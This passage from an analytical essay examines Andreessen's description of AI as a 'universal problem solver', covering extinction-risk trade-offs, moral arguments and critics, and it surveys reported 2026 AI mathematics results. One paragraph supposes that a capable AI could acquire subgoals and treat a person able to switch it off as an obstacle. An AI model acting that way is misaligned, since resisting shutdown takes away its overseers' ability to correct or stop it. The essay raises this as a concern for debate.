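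Saving lives raises the acceptable risk of extinction much more than increasing wealth does. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because longer lives and the risk of extinction are measured in the same units, and a person who is already comfortable gains little from more wealth but a great deal from another hundred years of life. Andreessen is therefore right to make saving lives the centre of his case, though under the same model a 40% risk would be too high even for an AI with those benefits.

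Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree and accept less risk. He also leaves out safety research, though he notes that it may be best to wait until such research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. A correction to his code in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

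### Is it murder?

Murder normally means killing someone on purpose. A politician who votes to slow AI does not kill anyone in the ordinary sense, and does not want anyone to die. Similarly, nobody calls a surgeon a murderer for retiring at 60, even if she knows that some patients would have lived had she carried on.

Andreessen has a better case than this comparison suggests, because he is accusing people who prevent AI, not people who merely decline to build it. Cutting a rope that someone else has thrown to a drowning man is much closer to killing him than failing to throw one is. Banning a medical AI that doctors already knew to be safe and effective would be quite like cutting the rope. But Andreessen is talking about an AI that does not exist yet, and nobody can be sure that it would save lives or that it would not kill other people.

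The motive matters too. Under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, it can be permissible to cause harm that one foresees but does not intend, as long as the harm is not the means to the good result and the good is large enough to justify it. A regulator who delays AI to prevent a catastrophe does not use anyone's death as a means, since the delay would work just as well if nobody died during it. The break-even calculation is an attempt to determine whether the good is large enough.

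Some philosophers think these distinctions matter little morally. In 1975 James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. A second man plans to do the same, but finds his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad as the first, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. Both men want the child dead, however, so the example does not show that intentions are unimportant. Consequentialists go further and judge acts only by their results. They think a person's intentions reflect their character but do not affect whether they did the right thing.

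If only results matter, deaths from releasing an AI too early count as much as deaths from releasing it too late, so Andreessen would still have to show which number is larger. He would also have to apply the same standard to everyone who could save lives and doesn't. Peter Singer did so in 1972, when he argued that well-off people do wrong if they keep money they could give to famine relief without giving up anything important. By that standard, a venture capitalist who funds a photo-sharing app with money that could have bought malaria nets is in much the same position as the regulators Andreessen accuses.

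## How critics and defenders have read the description

Few writers, if any, have discussed the "universal problem solver" sentence on its own. Most respond to the whole manifesto or to the lines around the sentence. For example, *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, by Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson (Current Affairs, 2023), quotes eleven of Andreessen's "We believe" statements, including the one about alchemy just before the sentence and the one about deceleration soon after it, but not the sentence itself. Bhalla and Robinson's objections are still relevant to it, because the sentence applies Andreessen's general claim about technology to AI.

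### Faith or argument

Bhalla and Robinson call the manifesto a "religious catechism" because Andreessen lists beliefs and offers a reading list instead of evidence. Meyer (2023) was friendlier in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published in Fortune the day after the manifesto. He wanted the same abundance but hoped for "less fundamentalist" routes to it. He objected that Andreessen attacked everything between his own position and the opposite extreme, including risk management, which Meyer thinks could help steer technology towards what people need.

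Three days later Fortune (2023) compared Andreessen's optimism to "blind faith" and contrasted him with two milder optimists, the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus. Ng had just told an audience that AI is "not the problem but the solution", which is nearly as sweeping as Andreessen's sentence. But Ng acknowledged people's fears first, so part of Fortune's complaint is about Andreessen's tone.

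Kevin Drum wrote on his blog Jabberwocking that he had not read Andreessen's manifesto and did not want to, because of its triumphalist tone, but guessed that he would more or less agree with a calmer version. He was answering the political scientist Henry Farrell, who had described Silicon Valley's outlook as a religion in Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023). Drum replied that the religion of progress is two or three centuries old and marked a real change in human affairs, because people before the Enlightenment expected their lives to stay mostly the same.

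Andreessen defended the manifesto in an interview with Pethokoukis, who said he had yet to find a word in it that he disagreed with. Andreessen said he was writing for a 22-year-old deciding whether to start a company, and had "amped up the feeling" to give such people energy. This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing footnotes, since nobody expects them in a rallying speech, but a poor defence of accusing people of murder. He also said he hoped to reach policymakers, who need evidence more than energy.

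### Solutionism

The writer Evgeny Morozov made "solutionism" a common term of criticism with his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He took the word from architects and planners, who used it for grand, narrow answers to problems nobody had examined properly. One of his examples was BinCam, an experimental dustbin that photographed people's rubbish and posted the pictures on Facebook so that households could compete at recycling. BinCam might well have increased recycling, but Morozov worried about a society in which people do the right thing for rewards and forget why it is right.

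Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, builds on Morozov and defines solutionism as treating complex social, political and human issues as problems with a single fix, often a technological one. He marked sentences that supported or opposed this thinking in 14 texts by seven technology executives and investors. He found that Andreessen's manifesto and June 2023 essay were both extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm. However, the method is rather hard on optimists, because suggesting better security software as an answer to AI-assisted hacking counts as excessive trust in technology, even if the software works.

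Bhalla and Robinson have better evidence for the charge. They point out that the world produces more than enough calories for everyone, yet 2.37 billion people lack adequate food. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries hoarded vaccines and refused to waive patents, which Bhalla and Robinson link to more than a million avoidable deaths. Andreessen lists vaccines among the technologies that solved a problem. Scientists had solved the technical problem within a year, but people kept dying because of who owned the vaccines. An AI that designs vaccines faster would not by itself change who owns them.

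Andreessen could reply that abundance makes such conflicts easier to settle. He wants technology to push as many prices as possible close to zero, and a government has little reason to hoard a vaccine that costs almost nothing to make. This argument probably holds for many goods, but it does not help when people want things that nobody can produce more of, such as a particular piece of land or control of a government.

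Other writers doubt that Andreessen limits himself to "material" problems. An essay in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, accuses him of applying technology to all of life's problems, "material or spiritual", and quotes his statement that technology liberates the human soul. The statement counts against the charitable reading of "universal", although he told his podcast listeners to look for meaning inside themselves.

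Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, has adopted the word "solutionism" as a compliment. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of essays on the website Freethink, he uses it for fully acknowledging problems while vigorously pursuing solutions, and he rejects both blind optimism and blind pessimism. He adds that solutions create new problems, so the work never ends. This doesn't really answer Morozov, because Crawford uses the word for an attitude towards problems and Morozov uses it for a habit of misdescribing them. Andreessen is as energetic as Crawford about pursuing solutions, but he spends much less time acknowledging problems that technology has caused.

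### Who chooses the problems, and for whom

Even if AI could solve any problem, someone would still have to decide which problems it works on. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare Andreessen's manifesto with texts by two research groups, one worried about human extinction and the other about harms that AI already causes. They conclude that he presents technology as the only viable way forward. The second group, the Distributed AI Research Institute, wants communities to be able to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it, a choice that has no obvious place in Andreessen's account.

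Vitalik Buterin replied to the manifesto as a whole in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and agrees that delay does great harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not reliably lead in the right direction. He proposes "d/acc" (the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential), which means speeding up technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack each other, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He wants more caution with AI than with other inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours.

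It is hard to tell defence from attack. The biology that helps researchers design a vaccine can also help someone design a virus. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also worked on AI, quotes him at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Nielsen writes about science and technology in general rather than about Andreessen's sentence, but his argument applies to it directly.

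Nielsen thinks it is more important to ask how much power a very capable AI gives to anyone, including an owner it obeys perfectly, than whether it will disobey, as many people fear. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that looked for weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. A universal problem solver would find such weapons for the cult. Andreessen's reassurance in June 2023 that AI has no goals of its own and that people control it therefore does not address this danger.

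Nielsen fears that AI will speed up the discovery of what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could cheaply follow to do catastrophic damage. He admits that nobody knows of such a recipe today and that he cannot prove one exists, partly because any recipe people can already describe does not need a superhuman machine to discover it. His argument gives a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much caution is warranted.

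The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether an AI would pursue the goals that people give it. His *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, published in June 2023, answered *Why AI Will Save the World*, though Wikipedia's article on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* presents his criticism as a response to the manifesto. Patel complained that Andreessen had questioned the motives of people who fear AI without engaging with their main worry.

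Andreessen's best argument on this point is that living things want to survive because evolution made them so, and AI has no such history. But a problem solver can also acquire goals as steps toward the one it was given. Even the General Problem Solver (GPS) set a subgoal of bringing the boat back across the river, because it could not reach its goal otherwise. A far more capable system might treat a person who could switch it off as an obstacle. Whether real systems will do this depends on how people train them, and Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster does not settle the question.

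The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about human choices. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he says he favours technology mainly because it gives people more choice, and that his belief that this is good is a moral intuition he cannot prove. He separates individual choices from collective ones, and says his optimism requires a belief about how societies will choose over the long run. His position is more modest than Andreessen's and easier to defend.

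### From a solution to a changed world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which discusses AI in general and not Andreessen's description. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a useful product, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around them.

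On this view, AI could find solutions to many problems while most people's lives change slowly. The best reply is that AI may speed up the later steps too. A factory owner had to rebuild, but anyone with a browser could use a chatbot on the day it came out, and AI can write much of the software that a hospital would need to adopt it. Nielsen expects very advanced AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks, though he thinks new ones will appear.

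Andreessen has moved some way towards this position. In a January 2026 conversation (Andreessen and Rachitsky, 2026, *Marc Andreessen*), he said the big question after ChatGPT had been whether AI could solve problems in fields such as medicine, science and law, and that the answer was yes. But he also said that AI would get really good at reasoning "in any domain in which there are verifiable answers". Although he did not present this as a qualification of "universal", it limits the claim to domains such as mathematics and much of programming, and leaves out most of politics. He also rejected the idea that AI "just kind of sweeps the world and changes everything".

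By June, Andreessen was arguing that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, not technological, according to his firm's summary of Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of that. They would disagree about what to do, since he blames regulation and they think some of the caution is sensible. If he is right about the barriers, the solutions AI finds will often go unused until people allow them.

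The firm's summary of Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, still uses the word "universal", saying he sees AI as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation" more than as a replacement for people. That description fits a tool that helps with any kind of thinking, whether or not it reaches a solution. Andreessen has not softened his comparison to alchemy, and told Rachitsky that AI "actually is" the philosopher's stone. The web usability expert Jakob Nielsen repeated the comparison approvingly in *Time to Build*, but added that humans still need agency and that only their willingness to act is holding them back.

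### What AI could solve by late 2026

The accusation of blind faith was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was general-purpose and not built for mathematics, so it is a much better example of a general problem solver than a program for chess or driving. Later that year, the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten open problems in fields from group theory to cryptography. Andreessen did not have this evidence when he wrote the manifesto, but the results in mathematics strongly support his prediction of general problem-solving ability.

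In mathematics, too, people can mean different things by "solve". In September OpenAI's models proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd notes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that the proof runs to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. As far as he knew, no human had read it in full. Gamburd comes closer to Andreessen's sentence than most critics do, because he attacks the lines about alchemy and thinking sand. In his view, mathematicians wanted to understand why a theorem is true, and a certificate that it is true gives them only half of that.

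The objection matters less in medicine than in mathematics, because a patient cured by a new drug may not care why it works. Understanding can also come later. After the Erdős result, mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that a Lean proof of one of the ten results "doesn't give me any understanding", but he found the key idea himself, deep in the paper. Gamburd accepts that people can presumably still read the Navier–Stokes proof, but he fears later proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime.

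Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however. Gamburd points out that a proof checker can show at no cost whether a system in training has succeeded, whereas in other fields developers have to pay people to judge the answers. Programming comes close, since people can test a program by running it. Andreessen told Rachitsky that some of the world's best programmers, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had begun saying that AI coded better than they did. Success in these two fields is weaker evidence about work that nobody can test quickly, such as teaching or diplomacy. "Universal" accurately describes the range of jobs people can give AI, but these results do not show that AI does them all well.

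Andreessen's own view of AI's economic effects gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. According to the summary of his June conversation with Girishankar, he argued that AI had already begun to reshape the economy but that its largest effects were still ahead. This fits their view that useful inventions spread slowly, but it would also fit the early stage of a fast transformation, so the support is only moderate. The mathematical results were only months old, and GDP does not measure the value of a proof about fluids.

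The year's results also support critics who ask who chooses the problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI set its new model to work on the remaining Millennium problems after its researchers heard rumours that two had been solved. The effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, so very few people could have made that choice. Even questions that cost little can go unasked. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could solve at least some of the ten problems once somebody asked them. Anthropic (2026) predicted in a February research roundup that tests of AI will have to move towards deciding which problems are worth solving.

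These results are weak evidence about solutionism, because nobody loses land or power when a conjecture turns out to be true. They are also weak evidence about whether AI will keep to the goals people give it. A proof checker rejects a false proof regardless of the goals of the system that wrote it. People have no such checker for a plan to reform a health service, so they would have to rely much more on the system having the right goals.
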